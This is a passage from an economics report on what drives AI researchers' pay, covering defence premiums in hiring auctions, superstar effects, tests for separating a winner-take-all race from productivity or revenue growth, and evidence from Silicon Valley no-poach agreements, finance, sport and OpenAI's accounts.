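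Average pay would not necessarily fall if more people entered the field. Glode's summary of *Compensating Financial Experts* explains that a larger supply of experts can lower the wage in each job but raise the average, because more of the newcomers become traders, who are paid more. Glode and Lowery argue that a tax on the traders' premium would not reduce trading, because traders would still earn far more than they could elsewhere. They also argue that if a pay cap covered only some firms, their experts would often just move to the others.

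### Which rival would make the hire

*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) studies auctions in which losing harms a bidder, and how much depends on who wins. It introduces the problem with the fight for control of the mineral-water company Perrier. The food company BSN first fought Italy's Agnelli family for Perrier, then proposed a deal that would give Perrier to Nestlé, a powerful competitor of BSN, reportedly because BSN feared the Agnellis more. The paper lists competition for star baseball players and economics professors among the possible applications.

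In such an auction, the most a buyer can sensibly bid is its profit from winning plus the harm it would suffer from losing to the likely alternative winner. With two buyers, the one with the larger total wins and pays about what the other would have bid.

An AI lab should bid more for a researcher who would otherwise join a close competitor than for one who would otherwise join a weak one. Suppose that two labs are level, a third is two years behind, and the researcher would save any of them 0.009 months. At a κ of 0.075, one of the leading labs gains $168 million from its own speed-up. It loses $144 million if the researcher goes to its equal, but only $24 million if the researcher goes to the laggard. It should therefore bid up to $312 million against its equal and $192 million against the laggard. Glode and Lowery expect the same of banks, with Goldman Sachs paying more to keep a trader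 from J.P. Morgan than from a small hedge fund that it rarely trades with.

Pay can also depend on which lab each bidder expects to win. To adapt an example from Jehiel and Moldovanu, suppose that each of three labs would gain $150 million from hiring a researcher. Two of them would each lose $100 million if the other won, but only $20 million if the third lab won. The third would lose $50 million if either of them won. If the first two each expect to lose to the other, they bid pay up to about $250 million. If both expect to lose to the third lab, neither has reason to bid more than $170 million, and the third lab hires the researcher for slightly more than that. Pay differs by about $80 million between the two cases, even though the prize and the researcher's work are the same.

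The lab that wins at $250 million ends up $100 million worse off than if nobody had made the hire. It would do better to announce beforehand that it will not bid, if the others believe it. The third lab would then win at about $170 million, and the lab that stayed out would lose only $20 million. An agreement among all the labs not to bid is harder to arrange. Jehiel and Moldovanu find that in situations like this one, every agreement among the buyers is unstable, even if they can pay one another, because some group can always do better by breaking it.

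A seller can even profit from selling to nobody when a sale would harm the losing bidders. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, give the example of Ukraine, which inherited a nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons, but they gave Ukraine money and other help as it gave them up, because they feared who else might get them. Jehiel and colleagues expect the price of a superstar to reflect a similar fear among employers that a rival will hire that person.

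Three labs that are level in the race fit this pattern. If hiring a newcomer is worth $150 million to one lab, it costs the other two $75 million each, so together they would pay as much to keep the newcomer idle as one lab would pay in wages. A researcher could hardly arrange such a deal with both labs, but a single employer can achieve something similar by paying for garden leave.

### Leaders and challengers

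A leader often loses more when a challenger enters its market than the challenger gains. Suppose that a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and that a newcomer with a patent on a rival product would leave each of them earning $30 million. The patent is worth $30 million a year to the newcomer, but the monopolist would pay up to $70 million a year to keep the newcomer from getting it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist may therefore win the race to a patent even when it is worse at research.

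Two replies limit this result. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, shows that it depends on the patent never being sold. If the newcomer can sell it, the more efficient researcher always wins the race. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, finds that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the incumbent gets the patent less than half the time. An incumbent that succeeds partly replaces profits it already earns, so it has less reason to hurry.

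Salant's objection is weaker when applied to hiring, because a lab cannot resell a researcher, but AI research is uncertain, which strengthens Reinganum's. Gan's contest favours the leader. If one lab is a year ahead of two level rivals, it can bid $250 million for a researcher who would otherwise join a follower, while the follower can bid only $201 million. In the model, though, each lab's ordinary business is worth the same whoever is ahead, so a leader risks no existing profits by succeeding. The leader's advantage also matters much less when the race is nearly over. At a κ of 0.75, the two bids are $2.5 million and $1.7 million.

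### Why the money goes into pay

Evidence from the United States suggests that when researchers are scarce, extra funding raises their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used survey data on scientists' wages and found that a significant part of any increase in federal research spending goes into higher pay. The effect was especially strong in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculates that, because the same work costs more, the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

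How extra spending on researchers divides between higher pay and more staff depends on how many more researchers the higher pay attracts. Suppose that a 10 percent rise in pay brings in about 2.5 percent more researchers. If labs double what they spend on researchers, pay rises by 74 percent and staff by only 15 percent, so the growth in spending greatly overstates the growth in research effort. The 2.5 percent figure is hypothetical, and Goolsbee's scientists are a much broader group than the people who can build a frontier model. For that smaller group, the share of extra spending that goes into pay may well be larger, at least at first.

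Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, criticises American policymakers for encouraging companies to hire scientists without considering whether universities would train more. Much like the subsidies he describes, belief in an enormous AI prize gives employers more money to spend on a workforce that grows slowly. Higher pay may eventually draw more students into the field, but hardly any of them could qualify within an 18-month race.

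Pay also rises at employers that do not take part in the race. Goolsbee finds that federal money makes scientists more expensive for firms that receive none, which crowds out some of those firms' research. If frontier labs bid up pay for AI researchers, a company with no interest in advanced AI would have to pay its researchers more too. Its higher wages would not be evidence that it believed in a race or that its researchers had become more productive.

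### Large pay gaps without a race

Rosen used the term "superstar effect" for the way small gaps in skill become large gaps in pay. Epoch AI illustrates it with the 2012 Olympic 100 metres, which Usain Bolt won by 0.12 seconds, though few people remember who came second. Actors can reach far bigger markets than truck drivers, and according to Epoch AI, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

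A large employer can also turn small differences in ability into large differences in pay, even for people who never appear before an audience. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that the most able managers go to the largest companies, where a slightly better decision is worth the most. Similarly, one AI researcher might raise a lab's revenue by 0.5 percent and another by 0.4 percent. The better one is worth $1 million a year more to a lab with $1 billion in annual revenue, and $50 million more to one with $50 billion. Growth in the AI market could therefore widen the pay gap between researchers even if no lab cared what its rivals did.

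Real differences in ability may also be large. Epoch AI notes that research may require several skills whose effects multiply, so someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each of four such skills would be about five times as productive.

In these models, firms' results do not depend on one another's staff, so an employer has no reason to pay a star more than the star brings in. A defence premium can push pay above that level, and the premium depends on which competitor would make the hire. Glode and Lowery expect the two effects together to make pay more unequal than either would alone. In the three-lab example, a star who does the work of ten is worth $1.35 billion more than an ordinary researcher before any defence premium, and about $2 billion more after it. The star's value stays at ten times the ordinary researcher's as long as labs defend both. If labs can easily replace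 the ordinary researcher, only the star receives the premium and the ratio grows, although neither has become better at research.

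## What each explanation predicts beyond the wage

As in the earlier example of a $6 million bid, a lab doubles its bid for a researcher if better tools double the months of lead the researcher adds, or if belief in a race doubles the value of each month of lead.

Economists call this an identification problem. The wage gives one equation with two unknowns, the months a researcher adds and the value of a month, and more wage data of the same kind would not solve it. Solving it requires another observation that responds differently to each unknown.

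### More customers, without a race

The value of releasing a better model a month early can also double because the number of paying customers doubles. The lab then earns twice as much from that month and can bid twice as much for the same researcher. Epoch AI notes that ChatGPT has almost a billion users and that the same few models serve them all, so one researcher's improvement can reach everyone at once. It expects this effect to grow as more people use AI and each person uses it more heavily.

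A lab with no rivals could still value gaining a month for this reason. In practice, some of the customers for a better model come from competitors, so ordinary product competition also creates a small race premium. It differs from the premium in a winner-take-all race only in size.

Pay that grows faster than current revenue is weak evidence of a race. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that lab revenue has grown about threefold a year, but it also notes that labs pay for most of their spending with outside investment. Investors who expect AI services to keep selling well might finance the same pay as investors who expect a single winner.

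The table shows what each of the three explanations predicts if it acts alone.

| Observation | Researchers produce more | Labs believe in a race | Product revenue grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers outside the race | Pay rises and staff stay | Pay rises and staff leave for labs | Pay rises and staff leave for labs |
| One lab pulls far ahead | Bids change little | Bids fall at every lab if the contest is decisive | The leader bids more and followers bid less |
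| Recruits from direct rivals | No extra pay for equal ability | Extra pay, especially with few labs | Little extra pay |
| Payment for not working | None | Up to the loss avoided | Only to protect product secrets |
| Bids for chips | Bids for researchers rise faster | Both bids rise in proportion | Both bids rise in proportion |
| Contracts | No particular date matters | Pay clusters near the expected finish | Long contracts make sense |
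| Output per researcher | Rises no later than pay | Does not change at first | Does not change at first |
| Binding limit on every lab's speed | Pay for product work holds up | The race premium disappears | Pay for product work holds up |
| Full and immediate publication | Pay falls, since rivals share the gains | The race premium disappears | Pay falls, since rivals copy the product |

### Employers outside the race

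A university has no stake in which lab builds advanced AI first. If AI tools have made researchers more productive, researchers at a university with the same tools should be worth more too. Higher university pay is not enough to show that productivity has risen, because universities have to compete with the labs' offers. Sanders and Schneier suggest that technical experts on modest salaries may reconsider their careers when they see what the labs pay.

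Staff numbers can help distinguish a race from a rise in research productivity. Suppose 10,000 researchers earn $1 million each, half at labs and half elsewhere, so each group of employers spends $5 billion on them. A race then doubles the labs' budget. If researchers can move freely, the same 10,000 people now share $15 billion, and pay settles at $1.5 million everywhere. Outside employers pay 50 percent more although their own research has not changed, and they can afford only 3,333 researchers, down from 5,000. If better tools had instead doubled the value of a researcher to every employer, both budgets would have doubled, pay would have reached $2 million, and nobody would have had a reason to move.

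Departures therefore show that something has raised the value of researchers at labs in particular. The cause may be a race, but it may also be that labs have more customers or are using powerful models they have not released.

### When the gap between labs changes

When the contest sensitivity κ is high, a 12-month lead makes another month almost worthless to both the leader and the followers, so every lab's bids for researchers should fall sharply at the same time. Better tools or higher revenue would be unlikely to cause such a fall.

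At Gan's own κ of 0.075, the same lead raises the value of a month by 11 percent for the leader and lowers it by 22 percent for each follower. Ordinary product competition would produce a similar pattern, because the lab with the best model attracts more customers. The test can therefore detect a decisive contest but not a mild one.

It also assumes that labs know who is ahead, which is doubtful if they keep their best models secret. And a follower that raises its offers may catch up because of the people it hires, so high pay and a close race would appear together even if closeness had no effect on bids.

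### Recruits from rivals

Among N level labs, slowing a rival adds 1/(N − 1) to a bid if all of a month's value comes from the race. The extra is smaller if part of that value comes from sales that do not depend on rivals:

extra pay for a rival's researcher ≈ race's share of the value of a month ÷ (N − 1)

If three labs are evenly matched, a 20 percent premium would imply that 40 percent of the value of a month comes from the race. This assumes that labs bid the most they are willing to pay and that the recruits being compared are equally able. The comparison group must also consist of people no rival lab would have hired. That excludes a new graduate with offers from two labs, since each lab has reason to keep that graduate from the other.

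The premium can mislead because a recruit from a rival may bring trade secrets, which would be valuable even without a race. Epoch AI adds that many top researchers also manage teams, so part of their pay may be for management.

Hiring from a strong employer can also cost more for reasons unrelated to rivalry. *It Ain't Where You're From, It's Where You're At* discusses "sequential auction" models, in which a worker's current employer and a would-be employer bid against each other. These models predict that the pay needed to poach someone depends on both firms' productivity, because a more productive employer can afford a better counter-offer. In Italian data, though, the paper found that starting pay varied far more with the firm a worker joined than with the firm they left. A large premium for recruits from rival labs would therefore be unusual compared with an ordinary labour market.

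The fairest comparison may be with recruits from an equally productive firm outside the race, such as a trading firm. That firm could also make a strong counter-offer, but hiring the researcher away from it would not set back a rival lab.

### Paying people not to work

Higher productivity alone cannot explain garden leave, since the lab gets no research in return. But the payment is a defence premium only if the lab is choosing to pay it now, and it may just be honouring an old contract. Firms in ordinary markets also pay to protect secrets, so garden leave shows that the employer fears what a competitor would gain, but not that it expects the race to end decisively.

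### Bids for chips

A race should make a lab want everything that speeds up research, including chips. Cunningham and colleagues set out the reasoning for a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible. For each input, such a lab buys up to the point where

price of the input = μ × research added by one more unit

where μ is the cost of a little more research, and is the same for every input. If research becomes more valuable, the lab accepts a higher μ and bids more for researchers and chips in the same proportion. Dividing the researcher's equation by the chip's removes μ:

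researcher's pay ÷ price of a chip = research one more researcher adds ÷ research one more chip adds

A rise in pay relative to chip prices would then suggest that researchers have become more productive. But labs can buy more chips much more easily than they can find more researchers, and extra chips make each researcher more useful. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a lab replaces researchers with computing power when their relative price changes. If this elasticity is constant, relative pay grows with chips per researcher raised to the power of one over the elasticity.

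Suppose a race leads labs to buy four times as many chips while their staff stays the same. Even without better AI tools, pay relative to chip prices doubles if the elasticity of substitution between staff and chips is 2, quadruples if it is 1, and rises sixteenfold if it is 0.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows how uncertain the elasticity is. One set of estimates runs from about 0.9 to 2.6. Estimates that account for the size of frontier training runs are about zero or below, which would mean that labs can hardly replace researchers with chips. One of these lower estimates uses only 16 observations.

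The same uncertainty affects a measure that Chan and colleagues propose, the share of research spending that goes to computing power. They suggest that a rising share could signal automation, but warn that larger training runs, changes in chip prices or waste could also raise it. A race could move the share in either direction. In the example of four times as many chips, a share that starts at two-thirds rises to 80 percent if the elasticity is 2 and falls to 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5.

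The tools also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools internally grew 100-fold in six months. Better tools can therefore raise bids for both chips and researchers, as a race would.

Data on how labs use their chips may help more than data on prices. Chan and colleagues suggest distinguishing automation from ordinary growth by comparing the computing power that runs AI systems inside the company with the power that serves customers. A race could also shift chips from customers to research, so this comparison is better at ruling out revenue growth than at proving automation.

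### Timing, contracts and output

A lab that expects the race to end has reason to care about when a researcher does the work, because followers may erode an early lead before the finish. If they close half of any gap every six months, a month of lead is worth twice as much at the finish as one gained six months earlier. In that case, the final six months account for 53 percent of the value of a researcher's steady work over the last two years of the race, compared with 25 percent if leads lasted. The lab would want to tie much of the pay to those six months and promise little afterwards. A lab that expects years of growing sales has more reason to offer a long contract.

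These predictions assume that the lab's leaders have a rough finish date in mind. They can mislead if the lab gives everyone the same payment schedule out of habit, or if a researcher who doubts the lab's prospects insists on early payment. Payment in shares doesn't help distinguish the explanations, since shares would gain value from either growing sales or winning a race.

If AI tools explain higher pay, output per researcher should rise no later than pay does. The comparison has to hold chips per researcher and staff experience constant. A lab in a race may give each researcher four times as many chips, which raises output even without AI tools. It may also hire less experienced people, which lowers average output even if everyone else works as well as before.

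### A speed limit or full publication

Suppose a rule set the earliest date at which any lab could reach each level of capability. Once those dates were holding labs back, extra speed would be worth nothing and the race premium would disappear, but a researcher who made existing products better or cheaper would still be valuable.

The fall in pay would somewhat overstate the race premium, because labs would also lose the benefit of getting their money sooner. In Gan's baseline, this benefit is less than a tenth of what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier. The true figure is probably larger, since he leaves out what labs earn from customers before the finish.

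Gan's common rule limits only the share of computing power that each lab puts into research. If a real rule instead limited only chips, labs might pay researchers more, because getting more progress out of the same chips would be one of the few remaining ways to get ahead. Gan notes that a secret advance would still improve a lab's odds even if every lab had the same limit.

Full publication also removes the contest in Gan's model. But ordinary companies would pay less for research too if they had to give the results to competitors, so lower pay would not prove that there had been a race. Partial publication is even harder to interpret because, as Gan points out, labs could release findings late or keep some private, which would preserve part of the reward for being ahead.

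No such rule is in force. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it covers safety controls and audits, not speed. In Gan's model, the accord leaves the reward for speed essentially unchanged, so steady pay after the signing would not be evidence against a race premium.

### When tools improve and the race tightens

If tools double the months a researcher adds and a race doubles the value of each month, a $10 million bid becomes $40 million. The race accounts for $10 million of the increase if counted first and $20 million if counted after the tools. Gan has the same problem when he explains why racing carries a greater risk of catastrophe than coordination. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference if he removes it first and 39 percent if he removes it second. Anyone who estimates the race's share of pay also has to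 choose an order or give a range.

Better tools can even lower pay. In Gan's equations, if tools double the speed of research at every lab, the takeoff shortens from 18 months to about 11. A researcher who makes one lab 0.05 percent faster, with or without the tools, then saves 0.0041 months instead of 0.0056, because there is less time left to save. If the value of a month stays the same, the bid falls by about a quarter, although everyone's output has doubled. If the race also intensifies, with κ rising from 0.075 to 0.10, the bid among level labs hardly changes. Pay would then reflect neither change, and detecting the better tools would require a direct measure of output.

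### When labs expect automation

Expected automation can raise the prize well before it raises output. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests into one score, has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 percent. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or training compute only if that figure were at least 15 percent, and they think it has been rising. A lab that expects it to pass 15 percent has reason to bid more for researchers now, even if they are only a little more productive than before.

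Pay should then rise when news changes beliefs about the future, and output should follow later. But an employer with no interest in a race might also hire early, to secure scarce people before new tools make them more productive. Contract length could help distinguish this employer from a racing lab. The employer would want to keep its researchers for years after the tools arrived, whereas a lab that expected AI to replace its researchers would need them mainly until the race ended. Pay may also seem to rise before output only because the figures on output arrive late. Chan and colleagues warn that many measures of automation record only what has already happened.

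## Evidence from other industries that bid for scarce experts

AI tools and beliefs about the race are changing at the same time, which makes researchers' pay hard to interpret. Other industries offer simpler cases, where employers began or stopped competing for the same people while the work changed little. The best-documented case involves secret agreements among technology companies in the 2000s.

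### No-poaching agreements in Silicon Valley

From at least 2005 until 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar took part in agreements not to recruit one another's staff. Senior executives made the agreements and often enforced them personally. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple employee in 2005, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, who promised to dismiss the recruiter within the hour. A whistleblower later prompted a US Department of Justice investigation, which became public in June 2009 and forced the companies to stop.

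If competition between employers raises pay, salaries at these companies should have been unusually low during the agreements and recovered afterwards, even though the staff were no more productive. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) estimated that the agreements lowered salaries by 5.6 percent on average.

Gibson's data come from Glassdoor, a website where workers report their salary, employer, job title and location. In *Policy Brief*, Gibson (2021) compares the eight companies with others in the same industries, most often Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. Suppose that after 2009 an engineer's salary rose by 15 percent at Google and 10 percent at Amazon. Gibson would assume that Google's engineers would have received a 10 percent raise anyway, and attribute the remaining five percentage points to the end of the agreements.

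A preliminary version of the study, Gibson's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2019), sets this out as an equation:

log of salary = usual pay for the job at that employer + change in pay for the job that year + effect of location + δ × number of agreements in force

The first term accounts for lasting differences in what companies pay for the same job. The second accounts for year-to-year changes in the job's pay across all companies. Gibson estimated δ, the effect of one more agreement on pay, at −2.6 percent. The standard error in Gibson's slides implies a 95 percent range of roughly −4.3 to −0.9 percent. About two agreements covered the average worker at these companies, so in this version the agreements lowered pay by about 5 percent in total.

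The timing fits too. Salaries at the eight companies were about 5 percent below those at the comparison companies from 2007 to 2009. The gap began to narrow in 2010 and had closed by 2012. Workers at the eight companies were also about six percentage points less likely to leave for another of the eight while the agreements lasted, although their chance of leaving for other employers hardly changed. The estimate for these moves is imprecise because few people reported more than one job.

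### Other reasons for the recovery

The agreements overlapped with a deep recession, and the recovery in pay overlapped with an economic recovery. The comparison with Amazon and Microsoft accounts for this only if both groups would otherwise have fared alike. Gibson therefore also compared technical staff with other staff at the same companies, since a bad year for a company would probably have hurt both. Evidence from a later lawsuit suggested that the companies may have enforced the agreements only for technical employees. Each agreement lowered technical salaries by about 3 percent relative to those of other staff, while the effect on other staff was close to zero.

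The agreements also had no clear effect on the salaries of human resources staff, who knew about them. Gibson suggests that the companies may have kept these salaries high to discourage whistleblowers, or that the staff may have searched harder for other jobs.

Competition from a company outside the agreements may account for some of the recovery. In November 2010, Google announced a 10 percent raise, starting in January, for all of its more than 23,000 employees. Boulton (2010), in *Google Raises a Ploy to Keep Talent from Facebook?*, interpreted the raise as an attempt to stop people leaving for Facebook. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the judge in the lawsuit noted that Facebook had allegedly refused to join the agreements. In an objection quoted in Latin Post's *Federal Judge Rejects Multi-Million Dollar Settlement in Silicon Valley Programmers' Suit* (2014), the workers'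 side also connected the raise with that refusal, though the workers had an interest in a larger payout.

Google said only that it wanted to reward its staff and attract the best people. Its quarterly profit had just risen by 32 percent, so it could afford the raise. But productivity is an unlikely reason for a company to give staff at every level the same percentage raise on a single day. The raise also can't explain the loss that Gibson found among technical staff relative to their colleagues, because both groups received it.

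Gibson's data begin in 2007, when many of the agreements were already in force, so they show pay recovering but not the original fall. Edward Leamer, the expert witness for the workers who sued, used the companies' own pay records to compare pay before, during and after the agreements. He found that the agreements lowered total pay by between 1.6 and 20.1 percent, depending on the company and year, with most estimates under 10 percent. He had no records from other companies, so he could not allow for industry-wide changes as Gibson did. The defendants' expert disputed his results and found that Pixar and Lucasfilm had, if anything, overpaid their staff, but Gibson's estimates support Leamer.

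Glassdoor's salary figures seem accurate enough for this purpose. In four comparisons with court records for workers named in the lawsuit, Glassdoor's average salary for the same job differed from the worker's actual salary by about $2,100 on average. For bonuses and other pay, the average difference was about $32,000.

### What the agreements can say about AI labs

The 5.6 percent is not an estimate of the defence premium. In the theoretical model in Gibson's draft, companies gain only from what their own employees produce and suffer no further harm when a rival hires someone. A no-poaching agreement can still lower pay in that model because workers get fewer outside offers. Gibson's equation counts every agreement equally, but a study could isolate the defence premium by comparing agreements between companies that sold competing products with agreements between companies that did not.

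The effect may have been larger than 5.6 percent. In the model, whenever an agreement lowers pay at the companies that make it, pay also falls at the company outside it. If Amazon and Microsoft paid less because their competitors did, the comparison understates the loss.

The same kind of agreement could have a much larger effect on AI researchers' pay, because fewer employers bid for them. Suppose each employer is equally likely to value a worker at any amount between $100,000 and $200,000, and bidding pushes pay up to the second-highest value. The table shows average pay before and after two employers drop out.

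| Employers bidding at first | Average pay at first | Average pay after two drop out | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $190,500 | $189,500 | 0.5 percent |
| 10 | $181,800 | $177,800 | 2.2 percent |
| 5 | $166,700 | $150,000 | 10 percent |
| 4 | $160,000 | $133,300 | 16.7 percent |

Pay in this example depends only on the number of bidders. No bidder loses anything when a rival makes the hire, and productivity doesn't change. Ordinary competition could therefore explain a jump in pay when a new lab starts hiring, even if no lab believes in a winner-take-all race.

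Incomplete data from the eight companies also suggest that employers compete more through stock than through salaries. Stock bonuses there were about 40 percent lower during the agreements according to Gibson's policy brief, and about 48 percent lower according to a summary of another version, IZA's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022). AI employers seem to favor stock too. Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data, reports that AI research scientists receive most of their premium over other AI staff in stock, while base pay differs much less. A study that measures only their salaries could therefore miss most of this premium.

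Employers also have a lot to gain from ending a bidding war. Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* estimates that the agreements cost workers about $28,000 each over five years, or at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies paid $435 million to settle, about a seventh of that. If AI labs made a similar secret no-poach agreement, pay could fall while each lab still valued being first enormously, so low pay would not be evidence that the race had become less intense.

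### Self-driving cars

The pay of self-driving car engineers might show what happens when excitement about a race fades. In 2016, a mention of self-driving cars was enough to get investors' attention, according to Blasting News' *Guerra dei talenti* (2026). By 2026, investors were more interested in "physical AI", a broader category that includes humanoid robots, drones and industrial machines. If the race had raised engineers' pay, that premium should have shrunk in between.

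The evidence is only anecdotal, and it doesn't show such a fall in pay. Blasting News reports that self-driving companies were under pressure to raise pay in 2026 because physical AI employers were offering these companies' engineers base salaries of $300,000 to $500,000. *New Data Reveals Why Manufacturers Can't Compete for Robotics Talent* (Dam, 2026), a press release from a robotics jobs site, gives median pay of $200,000 for robotics jobs at transport and self-driving companies in late 2025, compared with $102,000 in industrial manufacturing. Neither source follows the same engineers from 2016, so pay could have fallen and then recovered.

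Even a good pay record would be hard to interpret, because the engineers' skills are useful elsewhere. When investors lost interest in one group of employers, another group started bidding for the same engineers. If the AI race were called off, a trading firm or a robotics company might similarly hire AI researchers, which would keep their pay from falling by the full race premium. Pay could also fall below its pre-race level if a cooling race left many researchers looking for work at once.

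### Finance

Financial firms have competed for a small number of specialists for decades, and neither skill nor firm size seems to fully explain what they pay. According to Glode and Lowery, whose model of traders' pay introduced the defence premium, a 2012 study by Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef found that pay in finance was high even after allowing for workers' ability. The study also found that superstar effects, including those of firm size, explained only a small part of what finance executives had recently earned.

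The unexplained part could include a defence premium, but it could also have other causes, such as moral hazard, the temptation to take risks at someone else's expense. A bank may pay a trader far more than he could earn elsewhere so that he has a lot to lose if it catches him gambling with its money. AI labs might have a similar reason to overpay people who run very expensive experiments or know valuable secrets. Subtracting the estimated value of a researcher's skill from their pay therefore would not isolate a race premium.

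In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Glode made a comparison that comes closer to a test. He said that top Wall Street firms pay traders of interest-rate options about twice as much as traders of foreign-exchange options, and he attributes the difference to far fewer firms trading interest-rate options.

The model's multiplier of N/(N − 1), where N is the number of firms, can show how much of this gap the defence premium might explain. Glode and Lowery cite research showing that three banks dominate the wider market for interest-rate derivatives. The multiplier is 1.5 with three firms and 1.1 with 11, so traders of equal value to their employers would earn about 36 percent more in the market with three. Even if the foreign-exchange market had so many firms that its defence premium disappeared, the gap would be only 50 percent.

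This mechanism alone could double pay only if one market had just two firms and the other had a very large number, so much of the reported gap probably has another cause. Interest-rate options may involve larger sums, so that the same skill earns the firm more, or the traders may differ in ability.

Pay at AI labs is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a few leading labs pay researchers more than many smaller companies do, the gap may reflect the number of rivals, but the leading labs also have more chips and customers, which make the same researcher more valuable. Trading is also closer to a fixed-sum contest than AI research is, because research discoveries spread beyond the lab that makes them.

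Press reports suggest that banks compete strongly for some specialists. Managing directors who traded exotic credit derivatives reportedly earned an average of $3.4 million a year before the 2008 financial crisis. Some firms later paid a few specialists more than their chief executive to keep them from joining the very few competitors that might hire them. These reports cover unusual people and provide little evidence of how much of their pay came from the threat of a rival's offer.

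Glode and Lowery suggest that their model could also apply to the 1980s market for junk bonds and the 1990s market for collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold as securities). At first, only a few firms traded them and very few people could value them. Pay records from those markets could show whether the premium fades as a field matures, as the model implies.

High-speed trading resembles a technology race because firms pay heavily for tiny gains in speed. Large pay packages at these firms don't show that the race raises pay without raising productivity, since an engineer who makes a system faster may earn the firm a great deal. A more useful test would track engineers' pay when speed lost its value, for example after an exchange began to process orders in batches so that a tiny lead no longer mattered. If pay fell although the engineers' systems were as fast as ever, the fall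 would suggest how much of their pay had depended on being ahead.

### Professional sport

Baseball salaries rose steeply after free agency let players change clubs when their contracts ended, much as pay recovered after the no-poaching agreements ended. In both cases, more employers could bid for the same people. But the baseball example has no comparison group, and growing television and ticket income could have caused part of the rise.

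Unlike AI research, a league also has a fixed total output, because every game has one winner and better players cannot increase the total number of wins. Suppose three pitchers add three, two and one extra wins for their clubs, and clubs pay $2 million for each win. The pitchers earn $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. If a television contract doubles what clubs will pay for a win, their pay doubles to $12 million, $8 million and $4 million. An analyst who still assumed that a win cost $2 million would conclude that the three pitchers now added 12 wins between them instead of six, but could find the mistake by checking the wins in the league table.

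In both years of this example, pay ranks the pitchers correctly, but we can't tell from it whether they have all improved. Pay among AI researchers could work the same way. A lab might be right to pay one researcher ten times as much as another, and a tenfold rise in everyone's pay could still come entirely from a larger prize.

The comparison has limits. Clubs can put only a fixed number of players on the field, while a lab can hire more people or buy more chips. Anyone can watch a pitcher play and check his record, whereas much of what a researcher contributes stays inside the lab. Rival clubs can therefore judge a player more accurately than rival labs can judge a researcher, and a lab may misjudge someone's ability and overpay them.

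Glode and Lowery mention that star free agents might also earn a defence premium, especially when several teams in the same division want the same player. A general rise in baseball salaries cannot confirm this, because the premium depends on where each player would otherwise go. A study would need to compare the offers similar players received from teams in different divisions.

Sport also provides no evidence of what happens to pay when a race ends for good, because a club that wins the title still needs good players the next year. If the AI race has no end point either, high pay for researchers could last for many years.

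## What AI labs paid researchers in 2025 and 2026

AI labs do not publish what individual researchers earn. The most reliable figures are pay totals in company accounts, which cover salespeople and lawyers as well as scientists. Figures for individual researchers come from press reports, recruiters and rival executives, and the companies dispute some of them.

### Company accounts

OpenAI paid its staff an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*, takes the figure from a Wall Street Journal analysis of financial records covering about 4,000 employees. The Journal found that OpenAI paid 34 times the average of 18 other technology companies in the year before each went public. The next highest, Google in 2003, paid about a seventh as much after adjusting for inflation.

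That average comes to $6 billion for 4,000 people, almost half of OpenAI's revenue for the year. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports, from the company's audited accounts, revenue of $13.07 billion and research and development costs of $19.18 billion. Of those costs, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, most likely for the computing power used in training. The remaining $8.59 billion covered research staff, including their stock, and everything else the research division bought. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, they cost at most $8.6 million each on average, so packages of $100 million cannot have been typical.

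OpenAI's British subsidiary files its own accounts. The table combines figures from *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) with staff numbers from *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (Világgazdaság, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of staff | 55 | 110 | 2 times |
| Total staff costs | £60.7 million | £258 million | 4.3 times |
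| Staff costs per person | £1.1 million | £2.3 million | 2.1 times |
| Research and development costs | £48.2 million | £117.8 million | 2.4 times |

Staff costs per person at OpenAI's UK subsidiary doubled in the year that Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) attributes the rise to Meta's offers, but the subsidiary was also expanding its sales and marketing. Its staff costs in 2025 were £140 million higher than its research costs, so more than half of the staff costs went to people outside research, unless the research figure leaves out share awards.

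The subsidiary's revenue rose from £79.2 million to £293 million. According to Világgazdaság, the American parent company reimburses the subsidiary's costs and adds a profit margin, so higher pay raises the subsidiary's revenue whatever its researchers achieve. The increase is therefore not evidence that staff became more productive.

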